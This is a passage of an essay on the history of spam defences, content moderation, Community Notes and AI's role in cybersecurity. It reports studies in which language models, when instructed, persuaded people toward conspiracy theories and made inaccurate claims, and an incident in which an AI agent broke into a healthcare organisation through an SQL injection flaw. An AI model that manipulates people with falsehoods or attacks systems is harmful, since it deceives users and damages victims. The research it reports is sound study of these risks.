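The United States passed a national spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act, in December 2003. It allowed companies to email advertisements without permission, as long as they didn't disguise the sender or the subject, gave a postal address and stopped within ten business days of being asked. It also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a stricter California law that was about to take effect. The European Union had decided in 2002 to require consent first in most cases.

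The act did not reduce the amount of spam. By the estimate Laurie and Clayton used, spam made up about 65 per cent of email in mid-2004, and the security company Symantec put it at 89 per cent in 2010. Prosecutors sent several well-known spammers to prison, but people who controlled botnets from other countries faced little risk of prosecution. Congress had also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to consider a national do-not-email list. The agency advised against one in 2004 because spammers could use the list to find working addresses, and because the list would first require technology to identify senders reliably, which did not yet exist.

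But the law may have helped indirectly. Graham had predicted that stricter laws might not stop spammers from sending, but would help filters catch what they sent. Companies that wanted to stay legal had to include standard unsubscribe instructions, which a filter can easily recognise. Those that left them out were easier to treat as criminals.

### Cutting off the spammers' suppliers

In November 2008 Brian Krebs, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, gave two Internet companies evidence about McColo, a Californian hosting firm they connected to the Internet. McColo's customers included the people who controlled several of the largest botnets. Both companies disconnected it, without a court order or any new technology, and the world's spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight. But the computers in the botnets were still infected, and the people who controlled them found other hosts.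 By the following spring, spam was back at about its old level.

Spammers' need to get paid was a more lasting weakness. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright et al., 2011) traced the whole business, from the message to the website, the payment and the parcel, and argued that most defences attacked only one part of it. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another in minutes for a few dollars. But an online pharmacy also needed a bank to accept card payments on its behalf, and few banks would. The researchers placed more than a hundred test orders and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods they studied.

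Companies whose products the spammers copied began to exploit this weakness. They bought something from a site, identified the bank from the card transaction and complained to Visa or Mastercard, whose rules forbid illegal sales. The card network could then fine the bank, which usually closed the seller's account. In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues followed these banking relationships for two years and found that persistent complaints seriously damaged some sellers. Other sellers changed banks, disguised their transactions or screened customers to keep out investigators.

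Spam fell from 89 per cent of email in 2010 to 69 per cent in 2012, according to Symantec. The pressure on banks probably contributed, but a large Russian programme that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies also closed in that period, and Microsoft used a court order to shut down the Rustock botnet. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed. Pressure on banks also works only against sellers who need card payments, so it does not stop criminals who ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards, or who persuade a company's accountant to transfer money to the wrong account.

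### Google and Yahoo make the rules

By 2023 SPF and DKIM were more than fifteen years old, but many organisations still hadn't set them up properly. Senders gained little from doing so while receivers continued to accept mail without them. That October, Google and Yahoo announced that they would start enforcing the standards in February 2024. Anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let recipients unsubscribe with one click and honour those requests within two days. If recipients marked more than 0.3 per cent of a sender's messages as spam, Gmail could stop delivering that sender's mail to the inbox.

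These rules are stricter than CAN-SPAM, and no legislature voted on them. Companies obeyed because they risked losing access to so many customers. The newspaper editors who couldn't discipline Frederick Bonfils in the 1920s had no comparable power over him. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 per cent. Some of that drop will have come from spammers authenticating their messages rather than sending fewer. Microsoft adopted similar rules for its consumer email services in May 2025. The technology had been available for years, but its use rose sharply once large email providers required it, so this was a mixed remedy, part technology and part enforcement.

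Such power is harder to justify when people disagree about what counts as spam. In 2022 researchers at North Carolina State University reported that during the 2020 election Gmail sent far more of the Republicans' campaign emails than the Democrats' to the spam folder, while Yahoo and Outlook filtered more of the Democrats'. Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed the complaint in early 2023. The Republican National Committee also sued Google, which denied political bias, and a federal judge dismissed the case later in 2023. The researchers did not show that anyone intended the difference, which could have come from how campaigns wrote their emails or which messages users reported as spam.

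### Who can still run a mail server?

In 1994 a university, a small company or a hobbyist could run a mail server and expect other servers to accept its messages. Buterin argues that the need to fight spam has since turned email into an oligopoly, in which it is very hard to start a new service or host one's own. He counts this as a setback for defensive technology, because he wants such technology to make people less dependent on large companies. In the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao similarly thought that economies of scale had helped to concentrate email among a few providers.

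A large provider detects new spam campaigns sooner because it has more users to report them, and it can spread the cost of its engineers over more accounts. Gmail alone has more than 2.5 billion users. A new server starts without a reputation. According to CircleID, Camp and Liu noted that a computer sending email for the first time has a better than 95 per cent chance of sending spam. Gmail's distrust of such computers is reasonable, but it also affects legitimate new senders. Free storage and good search also attracted users to large providers, so spam is only one cause of the concentration of email among them.

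The oligopoly is a harmful side effect of successful spam defence. The harm is unusually hard to measure because, unlike the spam that reaches people, email services that never started can't be counted.

### AI-written spam and phishing

Clumsy English used to be a common sign of phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim trusts to get passwords or money. Language models have made that sign much less useful. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to examine malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained software to recognise AI-written text, using emails from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as examples of human writing. By April 2025 it classed 51 per cent of spam as AI-written, compared with about 14 per cent of messages that impersonated an executive or supplier to get a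 company to send money. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent. Spammers seemed to use AI mainly to polish messages and vary their wording.

Barracuda's filters had caught all of these emails, so the 51 per cent figure describes what criminals send rather than what people receive. It also depends on software that can mistake careful human writing for a machine's.

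The greater danger is that AI makes it cheap to write a different message for each victim. In an experiment published in 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 12 per cent clicked on the link in an ordinary bulk message. When an AI system searched for public information about each person and wrote a tailored message, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for messages written by human experts. In the break-even calculation, a sales rate that high would cover a criminal's costs even if a filter blocked nearly every message. But a click is only an early step towards a theft, and the volunteers had agreed to receive emails for a study.

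Filters have improved with the same technology. Heiding and colleagues also asked language models to judge whether emails were suspicious, and the best one detected more than 97 per cent of the phishing messages without flagging any real ones. Google said in late 2024 that a new language model, trained on spam and phishing, was helping Gmail block 20 per cent more spam. It also said that users had received 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. As before, it said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malicious software. Kaspersky estimated that spam's share of all email fell slightly, from 47 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025.

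So AI had not made the filters ineffective by then. But bulk mail dominates such averages, so a message written for one accountant barely affects them. Companies and individuals reported to the FBI that they lost $2.8 billion in 2024 to criminals who impersonated or broke into business email accounts. Many of the criminals' messages contain no link and advertise nothing, and some pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they come from a colleague's real account. A rule that staff must telephone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details can stop this fraud more reliably than a filter.

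### From the inbox to the telephone

Blocking spam in one channel makes the others more attractive to spammers. By the 2010s, internet calling had made telephone calls nearly as cheap as email, and callers could display any number, much as early spammers could write any return address. Congress responded in 2019 with the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to make telephone companies authenticate calls. The largest companies had to comply by the end of June 2021.

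The system, called STIR/SHAKEN, works rather like DKIM. The caller's telephone company signs the call and includes a rating of how much it knows about the caller. The rating is highest if the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, and lower if it knows only the customer or passed the call on from another network. The recipient's company checks the signature and can warn the recipient or block the call. But older telephone equipment can't carry the signature, and the call-analytics company TransNexus found that only about four in ten calls in 2024 arrived with one.

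The results are mixed. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, including wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period, which suggests that the worst calls became less common, though some people may have stopped complaining. Authentication can't account for the whole decline, because in 2022 the FCC also ordered companies to block a huge campaign selling fake car warranties. Many fraudulent callers now rent real numbers and get valid signatures. In August 2025 the FCC cut more than 1,200 telephone companies off from the American network for failing to meet its rules against illegal calls. A signature helps to show which company let a call in, but a regulator still has to act on that information.

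Text messages are harder to filter than email when encryption keeps the provider from reading them. Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times as much as in 2020. In November 2025 Google, whose filters had helped contain email spam, sued to shut down Lighthouse, a service that supplied criminals with ready-made fake websites for text scams.

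Better email filters probably pushed some fraud towards calls and texts, but cheap calling and mobile payments would have attracted criminals anyway. Email was still the most common way for scammers to reach the people who complained to the FTC in 2024, though reported losses were much larger for scams that began on social media, at $1.9 billion.

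## False claims on social media and the tools built against them

Social media companies can screen posts with software, much as Google screens email. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, the largest of these companies, once expected such software to solve most of the company's problems. In April 2018 he told the US Congress that AI tools might handle the linguistic nuances of hate speech within five to ten years, Quartz reported. He mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours, by The Washington Post's count, and expected it to deal with fake news as well. LeCun later credited AI with Facebook's progress against hate speech.

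### What Facebook's filters caught

The company, now called Meta, prefers to measure its progress by prevalence, the share of all content views that are of content that breaks its rules. Reviewers label a sample of views rather than posts, because one viral post can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, put the first published figure for hate speech at 10 or 11 views in 10,000. A year later Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported about 5 in 10,000 and credited AI with a significant portion of the drop.

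Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, was responding to a leak of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), Facebook's staff estimated in March 2021 that automated tools removed posts responsible for only 3 to 5 per cent of the views of hate speech and 0.6 per cent of the views of content that violated its rules on violence and incitement. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* quotes a senior engineer who doubted in 2019 that the company would ever have a model that caught "even a majority of integrity harms". In public, Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 97 per cent before any user reported it.

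All of these figures can be true at once. Suppose people publish 1,000 equally popular hateful posts and Facebook removes 40. If its software found 39 of those 40 before anyone complained, the software accounts for 97.5 per cent of removals, yet 96 per cent of the posts are still up. Facebook had also made it harder for users to report posts, which would have raised the software's share even if the software had not improved.

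Rosen conceded that this percentage doesn't show what the company misses, and argued that prevalence does. He had a point, because the leaked estimates counted only removals, but Facebook also showed doubtful posts to fewer people, so the fall in prevalence may be real. But prevalence is an average for the whole platform, and the company estimated that it caught only 0.23 per cent of the hate speech posted in Afghanistan, where it had no list of slurs in the local languages.

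Meta's reports give no prevalence figure for false claims. Reviewers can check a post against a written rule about slurs far more easily than they can find out whether a story is true. From 2016 Facebook paid outside fact-checkers to check stories, and its software copied their labels onto matching posts, so the remedy combined human judgement with technology.

### The filter's owner changes his mind

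In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and limited its filters to illegal material and severe violations. For lesser violations, Meta would mostly wait until somebody reported a post. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less bad material, but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts by mistake. The company loosened its rules on hate speech at the same time.

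Meta soon reported the promised improvement. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved while the prevalence of most kinds of violation had hardly changed. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook was also removing far fewer posts for hateful content, and a filter that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if it is no better at identifying violations.

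The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta reduced content moderation, and found a steep rise in violent threats, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025, as Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported. The evidence on both sides is inconclusive. A new president took office in the same month as the change, so political anger may have grown for other reasons. Meta's figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as hate speech.

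The software still worked as well as before in January 2025, but its owner decided to use it less, and no law or contract prevented him. Google has little reason to let more pharmacy spam into people's inboxes, but a platform that removes political posts makes enemies whatever it does, and a change of government can affect which enemies matter most.

Meta still relies heavily on AI where people mostly agree about the harm. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with cutting views of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 10 or 11 in every 10,000 to 7 or 8 within six months. Meta's newer systems also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. But Meta's figures imply that about 9 per cent of its enforcement actions on Facebook were mistaken in mid-2026.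 The company now also uses AI to help measure how often people see content that breaks its rules, so similar tools enforce the rules and help assess the results.

### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, a system that Twitter, now X, began testing in 2021. Volunteers write short notes correcting a post or adding context, and other volunteers rate them. People disagree about who is lying, so a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. X's software instead selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

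The software tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term adjusts for people who are unusually generous or strict. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software estimates from who tends to agree with whom, without any data on raters' politics. If a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note term is the note's remaining appeal after the software accounts for the other terms.

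The software finds these numbers by starting with guesses and adjusting them until its predictions come close to the real ratings. It penalises large numbers, and penalises large note terms more than large viewpoint numbers, so it attributes a note's popularity to shared politics where possible. In the basic version of the system, a note appears under the post if its term reaches about 0.4.

Suppose 90 raters are in a camp with viewpoint +1 and 10 are in a camp with viewpoint −1. The general mean is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and the penalties are small enough to ignore.

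| | Larger camp finds it helpful | Smaller camp finds it helpful | All raters | Note term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 80% | 0.5 | Appears |
| Note B | 90 of 90 (100%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 92% | 0.3 | Stays hidden |

For note B, the larger camp's average rating gives 1.0 = 0.3 + note term + note viewpoint. The smaller camp's gives 0.2 = 0.3 + note term − note viewpoint. Adding the two equations gives 1.2 = 0.6 + 2 × note term, so the note term is 0.3 and the note viewpoint is 0.4. Note B would win a majority vote, but the software attributes much of its popularity to the larger camp's politics and does not show the note.

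If four of the ten people in the smaller camp had found note B helpful, its term would have reached 0.4 and the note would have appeared. With only three, it would not have appeared, no matter how many people joined the larger camp. Either camp can therefore block a note, even a correct one. A false note that both camps liked would also appear, because the software measures agreement rather than truth.

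The notes shown to users seem fairly accurate. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, cite a study by outside researchers of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate.

### How much a late note can do

In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts. They suggested that notes arrived too late, after a post had already done most of its spreading.

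Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, seem to contradict this. They followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note. They used posts that had been spreading in a similar way but had no visible note to predict how each post with a note would have spread without it. After a note appeared, people reposted the post 46 per cent less than predicted. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent. Dividing 12 by 46 suggests that only about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come when the note appeared.

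The two results are compatible. Slaughter's team measured how a note affects a post that gets one, while Chuai's team measured the effect of the whole programme, including on misleading posts whose notes came late or never appeared. In a later paper, Chuai and colleagues also found a large effect once a note was visible. Misleading posts then spread 62 per cent less on average, and the odds that their writers would delete them roughly doubled.

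A system like this could therefore do more good by showing notes sooner or on more posts, but both depend on volunteers' time. In October 2026, 88 per cent of notes on X were still waiting for enough ratings, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, and the share had hardly changed in three years.

### Notes written by AI

X began letting AI accounts propose notes in September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined the first seven months. Raters found 18.0 per cent of AI notes helpful enough to appear, compared with 8.9 per cent of human ones. Each AI note that appeared had used about a third as many ratings as a human one. But AI did little to shorten the delay. Notes of both kinds waited a median of about six hours for a verdict, because even a note drafted in minutes has to wait for volunteers who disagree with one another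 to read it.

AI has since come to write most of the notes that readers see. Miller and colleagues reported that X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 per cent of the notes that appeared in June 2026. The number of notes appearing each day had risen by 86 per cent since AI writers joined. On 42 per cent of posts with a visible note, only AI had written one.

X created Community Notes partly so that it would not have to decide what was false. DiResta, who studies online rumours, argues that X has now taken back much of that power. The six accounts of X's Community Writer wrote more than 90 per cent of all AI notes in September 2026. Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as outsiders, and that human raters still decide what appears. But X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders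 have to pay.

X's Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor. When DiResta counted the deleted notes, about 9 per cent of its notes had been shown under a post, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific people. X's accounts therefore did not succeed mainly by writing better notes.

DiResta also built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes two obstacles. The first was that many local election offices block automated programs from their websites, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. The second was getting raters to agree on notes. During the Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count, and Elon Musk, who owns X,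 amplified the claim. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none received enough agreement to appear.

### Meta's version

Meta says its Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes by September 2026, after about a year and a half in the United States. More than 200 million Americans saw one in July. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The markets are different, and Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, has an interest in the outcome, but he convincingly explains much of the gap. Once a fact-checker had debunked a claim, Meta's software could label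 every copy of it, whereas each copy needs its own Community Note and ratings. Notes also don't reduce how many people see a post, as a "false" rating did under the old American programme.

Meta told a reporter that it now labels twice as many posts with notes on a typical day as its American fact-checking programme did. Even if that is true, the notes are on different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5 per cent on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta said its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

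One clear advantage of the notes over the old programme is that they can correct politicians, whose posts Meta had told fact-checkers to leave alone. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes in the month before the midterms and classed about a quarter as political. Some debunked politicians' claims, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

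In September 2026 Meta began testing the system in sixteen Latin American countries where its professional fact-checkers still worked. Its Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warned that notes were not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board wants Meta to keep both. Mündges complains that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep both.

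### Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs, and into them

Unlike a note, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot can answer each person's reasons for believing a claim. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

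This is impressive for a conversation of a few minutes, since many psychologists had thought that evidence hardly changes such people's minds. But the participants had volunteered and were paid. Someone who distrusts the authorities may never start a conversation with a debunking chatbot.

The same method can also strengthen false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and its usual safeguards made little difference. A second conversation could reverse the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but whoever runs the chatbot has to choose to give that instruction.

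People have a stronger reason to leave the instruction out in politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered much less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, or with claims that looked like facts and evidence.

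More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the set-up they tuned to be as persuasive as possible, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. This doesn't prove that the false claims were what persuaded people. A model asked for more facts may run out of true ones and start inventing them. The result is much the same for the listener, because few people check two dozen claims during a conversation.

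Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real campaigns. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that this was roughly four times the effect of typical television advertisements in earlier elections. Chatbots arguing for Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. The researchers had told the chatbots to be truthful, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

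Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to persuade busy people to talk to its chatbot, which is probably harder than changing their minds once they do. The models in these studies are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an operator could still ask them for falsehoods.

### Labels that show where a picture came from

Provenance labels record how a picture or video was made, which avoids having to judge whether it is true. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations formed in 2021. A camera or AI image generator attaches a signed record of how it produced the file, much as a mail server signs a message under DKIM. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. If somebody alters the file without adding an entry, the signature no longer matches the file.

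Manufacturers have adopted the standard faster than platforms have. Leica began selling a camera that signs its photographs in 2023, Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed theirs since 2025, and OpenAI attaches credentials to its AI-generated images and videos. But many platforms strip this information from uploaded files. In October 2025 journalists at *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with its credentials intact to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a notice in the description, where few would look. That month the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 AI-generated test posts.

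The signatures can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Anyone can remove a label by taking a screenshot, and a genuine, signed photograph can still appear above a false caption.

As long as most genuine pictures have no credentials, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing label. Email authentication had the same weakness until Google and Yahoo began refusing mail from large senders that had not set it up. No platform refuses unsigned pictures, and one that did would block most of what its users post. A California law signed in October 2025 takes a smaller step by requiring large platforms, starting in January 2027, to show users the provenance data that a file already carries.

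## What the record implies for defensive AI

Signed photographs and authenticated email both existed as defences, but too few organisations had adopted them. Defensive AI also has to be invented and then adopted, and money spent on invention may do little for adoption. Computer security in late 2026 is a good place to see which of the two is holding defenders back, because AI has already changed it a great deal and people seldom disagree about who the attacker is.

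### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Many plans for defensive AI build on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 definition, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats. The order in which technologies arrive matters even if, as a common objection holds, people will eventually build whatever they can. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus can save people who would die if the vaccine came a year later.

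In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for governments and funders. They observed that attempts at responsible innovation have mostly dealt with one technology at a time, although some technologies can replace others or reduce their risks. Government subsidies for solar panels, for example, made a less harmful substitute for coal available sooner. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach may help even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

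The effects of information technologies are hard to foresee because they depend so much on who controls the technology. A German official who paid for stronger radio transmitters in 1932 would have slowed the Nazis' growth until they took power in January 1933, and helped them afterwards.

### What Buterin added in 2025

Buterin's d/acc began in 2023 as a version of the second part of Bostrom's definition. It aims to make protection easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) illustrates it with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. People carry devices that detect the virus in the air, hospitals can make a vaccine from published instructions, and filters already clean most indoor air. These inventions end the epidemic within two months, but only because about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they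 test positive.

Critics who study AI safety told Buterin that this might be enough if powerful AI were fifty years away. But they argued that if AI matched human abilities within three years and far exceeded them three years later, there would be too little time to build the defences, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most convincing argument against his first essay. That essay had proposed no specific way to slow anything, but in 2025 he offered two.

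The first is legal liability for the damage that AI systems cause. Buterin would place it on users, because they decide what a system does, and also on the companies that offer or develop AI, because they can afford to pay. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for example by hacking it, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or a factory would then have a financial reason to secure its computers. Buterin prefers liability to detailed rules because such rules go out of date. For example, a Californian bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million.

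The history of spam suggests that making computer owners liable could help, since people whose computers belonged to a botnet had little reason to clean them while the spam went to somebody else. But liability could also punish victims. A small hospital that cannot afford to replace its old machines might be attacked and then sued.

Buterin's second proposal, for use if liability proves too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not those in consumer devices, would stop working unless they received three digital signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A project that needed 100 days of computing would need 1,000 days after a 90 per cent cut and 10,000 days, or about 27 years, after a 99 per cent cut, unless somebody found a more efficient method.

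This design avoids one danger of central control over radio, which let the Nazis choose what German stations broadcast. A body that held one of these signatures could not switch off a rival's chips and leave its own running, though it could still threaten to switch off everyone's. The scheme also needs chip makers, inspectors and governments to cooperate, and chips already in use would lack the necessary component.

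Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He expects that whatever a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop five years later, so people would have to use the extra time to build defences. His programme is now closer to Bostrom's original idea and depends more openly on institutions than it did in 2023.

### More flaws, more patches

Software contains flaws that outsiders can exploit to read files or take control of a machine. When developers learn of one, they write a patch, which every user then has to install. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in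 October (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, because developers can search their own code before anyone else sees it. But this advantage can disappear if customers are slow to install patches.

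Suppose a developer finds a flaw on day 100 and takes 20 days to write a patch, and a customer takes another 30 days to test and install it. The customer is protected on day 150, ten days before attackers have found the flaw and learned to exploit it. If AI makes the developer and the attackers ten times as fast but the customer still takes 30 days, attackers can exploit the flaw on day 16, and the customer isn't protected until day 42.

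| | Customer protected | Attackers ready | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 + 20 + 30 = day 150 | Day 160 | 0 |
| AI makes both sides ten times as fast | 10 + 2 + 30 = day 42 | Day 16 | 26 |
| The customer also installs patches in 4 days | 10 + 2 + 4 = day 16 | Day 16 | 0 |
| Or defenders get the AI 26 days before attackers | 10 + 2 + 30 = day 42 | Day 42 | 0 |

AI has helped both sides equally, yet the customer is now exposed for 26 days because the slowest step in the defence has not changed. A better tool for finding flaws would not solve this, because the customer would still be exposed for 17 days even if the developer found the flaw on day 1. In practice, defenders can have less time, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch has fixed.

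Customers have good reasons to test patches before installing them. In November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption, and experts told The Straits Times that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

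The bottleneck was therefore installing patches without breaking anything. New technology could still help, for example if AI became good at testing patches on copies of a customer's systems.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

In early November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws developers were finding. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two reports are compatible because the attackers were not relying on newly found flaws. NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses were novel and that good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

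One of the attacks he describes hit a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it where to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets a website visitor enter text that the site's database treats as a command. Programmers have known for more than twenty years how to prevent such flaws.

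Adoption had long been the bottleneck here too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency says that AI has not made established security practices obsolete, but has left those who neglect them less margin for error.

The attackers' tools also raise a problem for differential technology development. Many attackers used software that security specialists had designed for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They combined it with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with access they bought from illegal resellers. A funder who had paid for such software because it was designed for defense would have misjudged how people would use it.

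The NCSC's finding may cover only the attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker with a new flaw has every reason to stay hidden. The finding also may not hold for long. In December the agency followed it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that the newest models have changed the risk for every organisation. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency (NSA), is more hopeful about the long term. Johnson reports that Joyce likens the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

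### New cryptography before the emergency

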